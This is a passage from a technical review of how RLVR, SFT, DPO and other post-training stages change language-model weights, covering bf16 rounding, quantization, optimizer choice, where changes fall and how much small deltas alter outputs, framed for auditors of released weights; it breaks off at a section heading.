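The best evidence on both points comes from robotics. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for training vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements for a robot. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe keeps no master copy. Five of these train small add-on matrices at learning rates high enough for full-sized updates (those as large as the learning rate) to survive. The other four train full weight matrices and lose 12% to 94% of full-sized updates. The recipe that loses 94% uses reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000005.

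These percentages understate how many updates are lost, because most Adam steps are smaller than the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the size of the weights alone guarantees that 12% of updates are lost. Singh compared the weights before and after individual steps at that rate and found that the software had erased 79–99% of the updates.

Declared settings did not reliably show what the software did. For SmolVLA, a small robot model, Singh first read the code and judged the default to be safe, but running it showed that 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16 with no master copy. The program accepts an fp32 setting but does not apply it. The instructions for two larger models recommend an option labeled "mixed precision", although it stores most of the weights in bf16 and keeps no master copy. An auditor who reads "mixed precision" in a developer's documentation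 should therefore ask what format the optimizer held the weights in.

Released weights can help an auditor check whether the developer kept a higher-precision master copy. Given a learning rate, the auditor needs only the starting weights to calculate which weights no single step could change without such a copy. Singh did this for 40 published SmolVLA fine-tunes. At the default rate, 11.6% of the weights in question could not change in any single step, and in all 40 models the unchanged share was larger, with a median of 22%. A smaller share would have been evidence that the developer kept a master copy or used a higher rate. A larger share is weaker evidence that the developer did neither, since a short run with a master copy also leaves many stored values unchanged. The calculation is only an estimate at PyTorch's default Adam settings, which allow a step of up to 7.3 times the learning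 rate.

The robots also performed worse without a master copy. Singh scored each model on 500 attempts at simulated object-handling tasks. At the default learning rate, the larger model, π0.5, succeeded in 97.7% of them with a master copy and 89.0% without one. At a tenth of that rate, it succeeded in 80.9% with the copy and 5.1% without, though neither version had finished learning. The training loss was a poor indicator of this gap, because it still fell to 0.25 without the copy, compared with 0.19 with it. For SmolVLA at its default rate, the master copy raised the success rate by 10.2 points when the robot carried out 50 movements at a time, but by only 4.2 points when it planned again after every ten.

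These models learned by imitating demonstrations, mostly at higher learning rates than those used in reinforcement learning on language models, so the figures don't transfer directly. They do show that the discarded updates can carry useful learning. A small delta therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the training needed only a small change.

### Rounding at release

Developers who train with fp32 master weights usually publish a bf16 version and keep the fp32 copy private, if they save it at all. Rounding to bf16 returns every weight whose accumulated change is still below the threshold to exactly its starting value. This is why the rounded re-runs of OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage matched the release so closely.

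Losing so many changes barely affected that model's behaviour. Shiromani measured the same re-run before and after rounding, and its leverage changed by 3%. Rounding to the nearest value deletes the smallest changes but enlarges others, such as a change of 0.6 of a step, which becomes a full step. These errors partly cancel.

Deleting small changes is much more harmful. Shiromani tested this by setting every change of one bf16 step to zero. Multiplying the remaining leverage by the square of the remaining displacement gives the share of the original effect on the outputs that survived, which was about 55% for the OLMo 2 1B DPO delta, 24% for the Tülu 3 8B DPO delta, and only 13% for the Tülu 3 8B RLVR delta. The smallest changes that bf16 can record were therefore responsible, alone or in combination with larger ones, for most of what that RLVR stage did, and an auditor who filtered them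 out as noise would discard most of the evidence.

### 8-bit and 4-bit versions

To save memory and computing time, companies often run models with weights converted to formats with even fewer bits, which is called quantization. Miahi and Belilovsky extended their calculation to two such formats. In an 8-bit format with three fraction bits, the threshold rises to about 1/16 of the weight, and they project that 99.7% of the values would stay the same from one training step to the next. In a 4-bit format called MXFP4, the threshold rises to about 1/4 of the weight, and the projected share is 99.85%. These are estimates based on the sizes of the weights. They apply to single steps of a run that keeps its master weights, not to the quantized version of a finished model.

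Suppose a quantizer divides a finished model's weight range, from −0.1 to 0.1, into equal steps. Each step is about 0.0008 with 8 bits and about 0.014 with 4. If post-training moved a weight by 0.000122, one bf16 step, and the models from before and after training are quantized in the same way, the weight's two values usually round to the same number and the change disappears. But if the change carries the weight past the halfway point between two quantized values, the quantized weight moves by a whole step. The chance of this is the change divided by the step size, or about 15% with 8 bits and just under 1% with 4.

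Quantization drops most small changes at random and exaggerates the rest, and the average change stays correct. Releasing a model in bf16, by contrast, deletes all of them if training started from bf16 values. An auditor comparing two quantized models would see fewer changed weights but a larger distance between the models. In this example, the distance would look about 2.5 times too large with 8 bits and 11 times too large with 4. Real quantizers usually also store a scale factor for each block of weights, often based on the largest weight in the block. If training altered that weight, every value in the block could shift a little.

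Shiromani tested a similar kind of damage by dropping changes at random and enlarging the rest to compensate. For OLMo 2 1B's RLVR delta, keeping one change in ten shifted the outputs by a KL divergence only 2% as large as the full delta's, and keeping one in a hundred shifted them by 22%. By that standard, the effect of reinforcement learning could largely survive the random loss from 8-bit quantization, and much of it could survive with 4 bits.

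This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the rounding error that quantization adds to every weight. In the example, that error averages 0.0002 with 8 bits and 0.0036 with 4 bits, both larger than the change from training. Errors in random directions affect a model much less than an RLVR delta of the same size, but there are many of them. This arithmetic can't determine whether a particular gain in reasoning or a particular refusal survives quantization. An auditor therefore has to test the quantized model itself to learn how it behaves, and should ask for the weights from before quantization to learn what training changed.

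### Different probabilities from the same weights

Low precision causes a separate problem during reinforcement learning. Developers generally use one program to sample answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs carry out operations differently and round intermediate results differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training then treats answers as on-policy although they come from a slightly different distribution. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed reducing this mismatch by using fp16 instead of bf16, because fp16 has three more fraction bits, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller.

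Switching to fp16 would also affect how many weights a file shows as changed, which is separate from the mismatch in what the programs compute from the weights. At a weight of 0.02, the halfway point to the next fp16 value would be only 0.0000076 away, so three steps of 0.000003 would cross it, instead of the 21 needed in bf16. The same training would then appear to change more weights, even though it moved them no further. But single steps could still be lost to rounding, and Chen and colleagues found that direct fp16 updates follow the same learning-rate rule as direct bf16 updates.

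### How much of the sparsity comes from storage

The most direct test is to run the same training in both bf16 and fp32. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* while testing whether update sparsity, among other quantities, predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They report that training in fp32 produced models with identical performance and no sparsity, and they concluded that bf16 was the reason for the unchanged weights.

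The result takes up a single paragraph, which gives no percentages and doesn't name the model or the task. The paper's language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether the bf16 runs kept master weights, though it describes small updates as having no effect at all, which would fit runs without them. If the runs had no master weights, the identical performance contrasts with the losses in Singh's robot experiments, and how much discarding updates hurts performance must vary a good deal between settings.

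In Shiromani's GRPO experiments, essentially every weight changed in fp32 at all three learning rates. In his SFT and DPO runs on a 7-billion-weight model, 4–5% of the weights stayed unchanged in fp32, and these were entries for vocabulary items that the model never uses. Nobody has published the fp32 version of a large reinforcement learning run such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so the conclusion that nearly every weight changes in models of that size is extrapolated from much smaller ones.

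Zhu and colleagues object that precision can't be the whole explanation, because verl, a widely used program for reinforcement learning, keeps the optimizer's running averages and adds up gradients in fp32. They think the unchanged weights reflect a consistent tendency in where the updates go, which bf16 only makes more visible. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

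The point about verl is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train with precise arithmetic and still round the result. The OLMo 2 re-runs kept fp32 master weights, and 48% of the weights were still unchanged after the final conversion. The learning-rate test doesn't separate the two explanations, since larger updates would cross the rounding threshold under either one. But Zhu and colleagues are right that rounding only sets the threshold. Which weights receive updates large enough to cross it has to be explained by the learning rate and the structure of the network.

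In the models for which anyone has made the comparison, the exact zeros come almost entirely from rounding the weights for storage. Rounding doesn't explain why the changes are small, though. It barely altered the displacement of the OLMo 2 deltas, and Olmo 3's SFT stages left almost no weights unchanged in the same bf16 format because they moved the weights so much further than RLVR did. From a high share of unchanged weights, an auditor can therefore infer that most weights moved by less than a few thousandths of their own size, but not which weights training left alone.

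## Why the changes are small and where they fall

Rounding explains why so many entries of a released delta are exactly zero, but not why the weights move so little. Some researchers attribute the small changes to reinforcement learning itself, particularly its training on the model's own text. Controlled experiments suggest that ordinary training settings, above all the learning rate, matter more. The starting model seems to have more influence than the training data on which weights change.

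### The model's own text

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed the on-policy explanation that a model needs to change little to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Training makes a token more likely by raising its score, and the increase is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. An answer sampled from the model consists mostly of high-probability tokens, while an answer from a person or another model contains more unlikely ones.

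Their main evidence is that SFT on a model's own correct answers left most weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed nearly all of them. RAFT++, which repeats SFT on freshly sampled correct answers, left 69.4% unchanged. They also tested whether the KL penalty, which holds a model near a reference copy, was keeping the weights unchanged. The penalty had almost no effect. GRPO on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

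However, small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradients. The explanation also fits badly with Olmo 3's DPO stages, which used answers from other models but, by Shiromani's measurements, moved the weights no further than RLVR did. Mukherjee and colleagues count such answers as familiar if the model has already had SFT on the same data, but the rejected half of Olmo 3's DPO answers came from a much weaker model.

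Adam's updates depend on whether successive gradients agree. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at one step and Adam's running average of the earlier ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to the training data, which in reinforcement learning shifts as the model changes. Noise probably contributes too, since reinforcement learning gives a whole answer one score, while SFT has a target for every token.

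Training steps in unrelated directions largely cancel, as they seem to have done in Shiromani's GRPO run, so the weights end up closer to where they started than they would if the steps were aligned. The cosine for a whole model mostly reflects the weights with the largest gradients, so a value of 0.997 doesn't mean that every weight moves steadily during SFT.

### A limit on each step

Zhu and colleagues give a more formal account, the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits the size of each reinforcement learning step, the second steers the step towards certain parts of the network, and the third is rounding.

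The first gate rests on how policy-gradient methods work. A step only makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, so the outputs after the step stay close to the outputs before it. Clipping, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set range, has this effect even without a KL penalty. Suppose the KL divergence caused by one step is at most $K$, and the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses. Then

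$$K \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

If moving the weights in any direction would noticeably change the outputs, and the outputs aren't allowed to change much, then the weights can't move far. For a model with two weights whose Fisher values are 100 and 1, $\mu$ is 1. With $K$ at 0.005, the bound on the distance is 0.1. If only one weight moved, the second could move the full 0.1, but the first could move only 0.01.

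The result assumes that the model's log-probabilities are smooth, that the step is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, and that the Fisher information has a lower limit. The last assumption is the most demanding. If the second weight's Fisher value were 0.0001 instead of 1, the bound would rise from 0.1 to 10 and would no longer restrict anything. Large models appear to have many such flat directions. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) analysed the gradients of a Qwen model with 490 million weights and estimated that about 44 directions account for nearly all of their variation.

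The theory's first gate requires the update to stay in directions with a reasonably high $\mu$, but the second steers it towards directions of low curvature, where the bound is weakest. Zhu and colleagues regard measuring curvature directly as too computationally demanding for long reasoning answers, so they don't estimate $\mu$. The bound also covers only one step, so a thousand steps that each satisfy it could together move the weights a thousand times as far.

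The inequality holds for any training method whose steps change the outputs by no more than $K$, not just reinforcement learning. It makes small changes plausible, but it can't by itself explain why RLVR moves the weights about a hundredth as far as Olmo 3's SFT did.

### Separating the text from the learning rate

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually change several things at once, including the source of the text, the objective and the learning rate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these separately using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The student can learn from its own answers or from the teacher's, with everything else held fixed.

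In the main experiments, the team trained Llama models with 1 billion weights for 150 steps on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They used two learning rates and both directions of KL divergence, with three random seeds for each combination of settings. Forward KL penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL penalises it most for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

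| Learning rate | Weights unchanged | Average change in scores on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 85.3–89.6% | at most 1.3 points |
| 0.00005 | 51.9–60.0% | down 11.2–14.0 points |

The ranges cover both sources of text and both directions of KL divergence. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own, which is the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts. On the arithmetic task, the unchanged share fell roughly linearly as the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00006. The lower rate didn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because with forward KL the students scored 71–73% at both rates on the tasks they had trained on.

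Piskorz and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001, so the exact percentages depend partly on that tolerance. But the gap between the two rates is far too wide for the tolerance to matter much.

The findings only partly carry over to RLVR. They show that on-policy text alone isn't enough to make changes sparse, nor is imitation alone enough to make them dense. But a teacher's probabilities give a detailed target at every token, which probably makes the gradients less noisy than those from a single pass-or-fail score per answer. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, so the teacher's text may not have differed much from the student's own. The lower of the two learning rates was still about three times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and RLVR runs often last much longer than 150 steps.

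Mukherjee and colleagues drew some of their comparisons from public checkpoints and acknowledge that full controls were too expensive, so a difference in learning rates could explain part of what they attributed to the text. The learning rate is therefore one of the first settings an auditor should ask for, because the number of changed weights and the distance are both hard to interpret without it.

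### Other optimizers reach the same accuracy

The choice of optimizer can change the count even more than the learning rate does. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models with GRPO using AdamW (the common variant of Adam) and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. They also tested two intermediate methods. RMSProp divides by the typical gradient size but keeps no running average of direction, and SGD with momentum does the reverse. The results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics were:

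| Optimizer | Divides by gradient size | Weights unchanged | Mean score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | 91.30% | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | yes | 86.47% | 71.1% |
| SGD | no | 99.99% | 70.0% |
| SGD with momentum | no | 99.99% | 67.3% |

The team reports that SGD changed 0.02–0.46% of the weights across two model families, three kinds of task and two reinforcement learning algorithms, though its figure for Qwen3-8B is lower, at 0.01%. In a 500-step run on puzzles that grew harder as the model improved, SGD changed 0.2% of the weights, compared with 13.3% for AdamW. SGD scored within 0.6 points of AdamW in that run when answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long.

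Adam probably changes more weights than SGD because it divides by gradient size, which lets tiny but steady gradients add up to a visible change in the stored values. Under SGD, the same weights barely move. Most of the weights that change in an ordinary reinforcement learning run may therefore change because of Adam, not because the task needs them to. However, the counts only record whether a weight changed by more than 0.00001, so they don't show that the SGD models stayed closer to their starting weights. SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, and the few weights that did change could have moved a long way.

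Evolution strategies, which use no gradients, have the opposite effect. At each iteration, the program makes copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the model towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, using 200 training examples for each of four tasks.

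On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. The length of the weight delta was 87.28 with evolution strategies and 1.00 with GRPO. After the model had learned all four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO and had left 2.1% of them unchanged, compared with 87.7% for GRPO.

Nearly all of that extra movement is noise. Hoy and colleagues derive that in directions that don't affect the score, the method takes a random walk whose length after $T$ iterations is

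$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d\,T}{N}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of weights and $N$ the number of noisy copies. Their settings were 0.00075, 4 billion and 30. For the 100 iterations spent on Countdown, the formula gives 87, almost exactly the measured length, and for the 400 iterations on all four tasks it gives 173, which again matches. A random walk with no learning at all would have gone about as far.

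This comparison also tests how much a limit on KL divergence restricts how far the weights move. On Countdown, evolution strategies shifted the model's outputs by 0.21, less than GRPO's 0.38, but moved the weights 87 times as far. The noise did reduce accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO's accuracy rose slightly. Still, a model can evidently learn from rewards on its own answers even when its weights move far.

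Ordinary RLVR produces small weight changes because it uses Adam at a low learning rate and the steps partly cancel. An auditor who finds a large, dense change can't rule out reinforcement learning, because the developer may have used a different optimizer. A small change is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning, since DPO and short SFT runs at a low learning rate produce small changes too.

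### Different runs change many of the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate training runs have considerably more of their weight changes in common than they would if training picked weights at random. By chance, two runs that each changed 37% of the weights would share 37% of their changes. The researchers compared two DPO runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, then runs with different data, and finally a DPO run and a PRIME run that differed in both seed and data.

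| What differed between the runs | Share of one run's changed weights that the other also changed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

Both runs in the third comparison started from the same model, but it was a different model from the one used in the other two comparisons. Each row shows the overlap in one direction, as the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. The share can be lower in the other direction when one run changed more weights than the other, but the share expected by chance is then lower in the same proportion.

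Changing the data reduced the overlap no more than changing the seed did. If the data had largely determined which weights change, the two runs on the same data should have overlapped much more than the two on different data. The test is imperfect because the run on the second dataset changed only 14.6% of the weights, and these may have been the ones that change most easily under any training.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five released RLVR models, all trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but on different data. They measured the overlap between models' changes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that changed in both models divided by the number that changed in at least one. In one block of the network, the index averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows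 or columns of the matrices. In a training run that Zhu and colleagues did themselves, the stripes were already present at step 240 and stayed in place as more weights changed.

Rounding could produce much of this overlap. Whether a change registers depends on the weight's size, and both runs start with the same sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's weights register a change 65% of the time and the other half only 9% of the time. Each run then changes 37% of the weights. Even if the two runs are otherwise independent, they share

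$$\frac{0.5\times0.65^2+0.5\times0.09^2}{0.37}\approx 58\%$$

of their changes, nearly as many as in the experiment with two seeds. A fairer baseline would compare only weights of similar size. An overlap above the simple chance level therefore shows that the starting model affects which changes are visible, but not that training aimed at those weights.

### Principal weights and the rotation test

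Zhu and colleagues believe that the structure of the pretrained network steers the updates. To test this, they looked at what they call principal weights. A matrix can be split into components ordered by how much each contributes, and adding the largest few gives a simplified version of it. The principal weights are those with the largest values in this simplified matrix. Earlier work had found that disturbing them does serious damage to reasoning.

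RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and the smallest weights more often. Principal weights also changed less often than chance would predict in models trained for web research and other multi-step tasks, and in models trained with DPO on human preferences. The changes fell in similar places even though the models were trained to do very different things.

The number format again explains part of the pattern, since principal weights tend to be large and bf16 hides small changes to large weights. Zhu and colleagues also report that RLVR hardly rotates the main components of each matrix, while SFT rotates them much more. But by their theorem, the maximum possible rotation shrinks as the delta gets smaller, so we should expect RLVR's small deltas to cause little rotation wherever they fall. Comparing RLVR with SFT at the same delta size would be more informative.

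Their experiments with restricted training depend less on counting. When they trained only the non-principal and very small weights, about 70% of the total, the model followed nearly the same course as in full training and reached similar accuracy. Training only the top half of the principal weights gave the slowest progress of any subset they tried. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its add-on matrices from the main components, did no better than ordinary LoRA in their tests and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

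*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) complicates the last result. In its experiments, PiSSA also collapsed, but so did MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components instead of the largest. If starting from the largest components caused the collapse, MiLoRA should have remained stable.

Shiromani's measurements also count against the idea that RLVR favors directions of low curvature. If training avoided sensitive weights, his measure of where the largest changes fall would be below 1, but it ranged from 0.99 to 2.0 for the RLVR deltas. Storage may account for some of the excess over 1, because the value for OLMo 2 1B's DPO delta rose from 1.26 to 1.65 when he set more of its small changes to zero. Neither set of results is conclusive, because principal weights are only a proxy for sensitive ones.

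The strongest evidence that the location of the changes depends on the starting model comes from a rotation experiment. In an attention layer, the output of one matrix feeds directly into another. Rotating the first matrix and applying the opposite rotation to the second changes all their individual weights but not what the layer computes. Zhu and colleagues did this to selected layers of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, and then repeated the original training. The overlap between the weights that changed in the two runs fell to the chance level in the altered layers but stayed high everywhere else.

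The rotation left the model's behaviour, the task and the data unchanged, so the starting values of the weights must have determined where the changes fell. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that the geometry of the network steers the updates. However, rotation changes the size of every weight, and therefore which small updates survive rounding. It also changes each weight's gradient, which affects the updates because Adam computes them separately for each weight. The experiment traces the pattern to the starting weights but does not separate these mechanisms.

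### Which weights receive large gradients

Zhang and colleagues connect location to Fisher information. Let $F_i$ be the Fisher value of weight $i$ alone, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to that weight. They prove that the weight's expected gradient $g_i$ in reinforcement learning satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the average variance of the reward across answers to the same question. The proof writes the gradient as the average product of two quantities, namely how far an answer's reward is from the mean and how sensitive the answer's probability is to the weight. Such an average can't exceed the product of their typical sizes.

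With pass-or-fail rewards, the first factor can never exceed 0.5. For a question that the model answers correctly a quarter of the time, it is 0.43, so a weight with a Fisher value of 0.0001 would have an expected gradient of at most 0.0043. SFT has the same kind of bound, but its first factor depends on how much more probable the example answers are under their source than under the model. An answer that is 100 times more probable under its source contributes 99 instead of a fraction. This difference strengthens the on-policy explanation, at least for gradients.

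The paper also offers a reason why most Fisher values are low on a model's own text. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that raises the scores of all drinks equally has little effect on the choice between them, so its Fisher value at that point is small. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the average Fisher value was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and it fell to 4% after 1,000 steps of training. This comparison doesn't show that Fisher values are lower on the model's own text than on someone else's, because no real training text looks like uniformly random tokens.

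Zhang and colleagues tested whether Fisher values measured before training identify weights that matter during it. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. They then trained only the top-ranked weights and froze the rest. Training all the weights raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 22.65% to 56.41%. The first two columns of results below show the accuracy when the same number of weights were trained but chosen in different ways.

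| Weights trained | Highest Fisher values | Random choice | Share of the full gain, Fisher choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.41% | 23.90% | 85% |
| 1% | 55.03% | 31.07% | 96% |
| 5% | 56.01% | 47.59% | 99% |

The selection used only the model and a set of prompts, with no rewards, so it identified the most useful weights for mathematics training before any of that training began. However, the result doesn't explain which weights change in an ordinary run. As the team notes, its bound covers the gradient at a single step, not the accumulated change. Adam further weakens the link between a weight's gradient and its accumulated change, because it largely evens out step sizes across weights.

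### Random weights can work as well

The poor results for random choices conflict with those of Adewuyi and colleagues, who found that training almost any 1% of the weights works as well as training all of them. They drew 20 random sets of that size from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and trained each separately on mathematics. Nearly all the resulting models matched or exceeded full training, although any two sets had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common. Smaller random sets, down to 0.05% of the weights, came close to full training. Below about 0.01%, performance fell sharply, and training with random sets collapsed more often than full training did.

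The learning rate probably explains the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate, 0.0000005, for every set of weights. Adewuyi and colleagues tuned it, using 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%. Adam moves each weight by about the same amount, so the first-order improvement from one step is roughly the learning rate times the sum of the gradients' sizes. A random 1% of the weights has about 1% of that sum, so a rate 100 times higher gives about the same improvement. Weights chosen for high Fisher values have a much larger share of the sum, so they need a smaller increase in the rate.

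The two experiments also differed in model, task and length, so the explanation remains a conjecture until someone repeats Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a learning rate tuned for each set of weights. If it is right, training high-Fisher weights is the most efficient way to teach the model, but far from the only way. Training a random 1% of the weights at 100 times the learning rate would change at most that 1%, fewer than full training with Adam usually changes. But if the steps added up in a similar way, it would move the model about ten times as far as full training.

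Mukherjee and colleagues identified the weights that had changed in a finished run, then trained only those weights from the same starting point. The new model scored slightly higher than the one from the original run, by 1.6 points on average for DPO and 2.4 for PRIME. Training those weights was therefore sufficient, but the results with random sets suggest that training many other sets would have been too. A developer who wanted a behaviour to be stored in an unusual part of the network could probably put it there by freezing the rest during training.

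### Shared locations, unrelated directions

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions, because a weight counts as changed whether it rises or falls. Wu and colleagues compared the directions of deltas from independent RLVR models, layer by layer, for one pair of models with 1.5 billion weights each and another pair with 7 billion each. Both models in each pair had trained on mathematics from the same starting point, but the cosine similarity of their deltas was close to zero in nearly every layer.

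Two random lists of ten million numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003. A value of 0.02 between two runs' deltas would therefore be clear evidence that they share something, even though it would look like zero on a chart. The runs may share a small component that accounts for much of what they learned, while most of each delta is specific to its run. This is plausible because successive reinforcement learning gradients agree only weakly.

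Wu and colleagues think RLVR models combine badly because their deltas have near-zero similarity. Merging two of their 7-billion-weight models by any of several standard methods gave lower accuracy on school mathematics problems than the two models' average, while merging SFT models raised it. But near-zero similarity alone doesn't make a merger fail. Hoy and colleagues found that the deltas from GRPO and evolution strategies were also nearly at right angles, yet models part of the way between the two trained models showed no large drop in accuracy.

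An auditor cannot reliably tell what a training run taught by checking whether its weight delta points the same way as one in a library of reference deltas, such as a delta from honest mathematics training. Deltas from independent RLVR runs can look unrelated even when the runs taught the same subject from the same starting weights. A map of which weights changed can look familiar whatever the developer taught, so it is better evidence of which model the training started from than of what the training was for.

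## How much behaviour a small weight change can alter

RLVR typically changes a model's weights by about a thousandth of their norm, yet the trained model may solve several times as many competition problems as it did before training. This can happen because some combinations of weight changes affect a model's outputs far more than others of the same size. Leverage measures how much of a weight change's effect comes from its direction rather than its size.

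### From a delta to its leverage

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a delta changes the score of token $y$ by $a_y$. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it starts out flat, and the first term that matters is the squared one:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a) = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_y p(y)\,a_y^2 - \big(\sum_y p(y)\,a_y\big)^2\Big)$$

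The variance weights each token by its current probability $p(y)$. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. With two tokens at 50–50, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005. With the tokens at 99–1, the same change gives only 0.0002, so a confident prediction is harder to shift.

Shiromani averages this over about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code, then divides by the squared relative displacement:

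$$c(\Delta) = \frac{\text{average KL}}{\left(\lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert\theta_0\rVert\right)^2}$$

Doubling a delta quadruples both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so $c$ depends only on the delta's direction. He then computes $c$ for random deltas from the same starting checkpoint, in which every weight changes by an independent random amount. Leverage is the ratio of the two:

$$\rho = \frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})}$$

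For Qwen2.5-0.5B, $c(\text{random})$ is about 98. His GRPO run at the lowest learning rate ended with a relative displacement of 0.00034, and a random weight change of that length would produce a KL divergence of about 0.000011 per token. The actual weight change had a leverage of 300, so its KL divergence was about 0.0034 per token, roughly equivalent to shifting a two-way choice from 50–50 to 54–46.

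The table gives the values for released models, mostly Olmo 3 7B. The last column belongs to the sign-flip test described further on.

| Training stage | Leverage | Effect relative to the same changes with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, two long windows | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| SFT | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RLVR directly from the base model | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | 410–665 | 264–533 |
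| DPO | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

Long stretches of pretraining change a model's outputs on ordinary prose about as much as adding random noise of the same size to the weights would. Shiromani attributes this to noise from individual training steps, which builds up in every direction until it outweighs the useful part of the weight change. On mathematics and code, though, some of the long stretches he measured had a leverage as high as 25.

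High leverage isn't unique to reinforcement learning, so an auditor can't identify a training method from leverage alone. In Shiromani's own SFT run at the lowest learning rate, leverage started at 267 and fell to 35 as the model moved further from its starting point, while in the GRPO runs it stayed between 200 and 320. The low value for Olmo 3's SFT stages therefore partly reflects how far they moved the model. Leverage also depends on the training recipe. On OLMo 2 1B, the released DPO recipe had about five to six times the leverage of a plain DPO recipe at the same displacement, mainly because of its loss function and larger batches.

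### Distance still counts

Leverage is an exchange rate, so the total effect also depends on how far the weights moved. Multiplying leverage by the squared displacement gives a rough total:

| Delta | Displacement | Leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT from the base model | 0.162 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.00084 | 22,570 | 0.016 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO after SFT | 0.00088 | 6,165 | 0.0048 |
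| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR on mathematics from the base model | 0.00127 | 710 | 0.0011 |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR after DPO | 0.00108 | 665 | 0.00078 |

By this calculation, SFT changed the outputs about 130 times as much as RLVR on mathematics, although its leverage was less than a hundredth of RLVR's. Both weight changes start from the same base model, so they can be compared fairly directly. The changes in the other rows start from different checkpoints, where a random change of a given length may have more or less effect.

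The factor of 130 depends heavily on the choice of text. For the same pair of deltas, it falls to about 19 on a short file of worked mathematics problems and rises to about 700 on Wikipedia articles, because the effect of the RLVR run is concentrated on mathematics. The averages also depend heavily on a few positions. In the released deltas, the top 1% of positions account for 11–44% of the total. The squared-term approximation is poor for long deltas. In the two longest of six that Shiromani checked, the actual KL divergence was 1.2 to 2.1 times the approximate value, so the table may understate the effect of SFT.

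KL divergence also doesn't measure how important a change is. SFT may change the wording and layout of every answer, which adds up to a large KL divergence, while RLVR changes fewer choices, but ones that decide whether the answer is right.

### The information is in the signs

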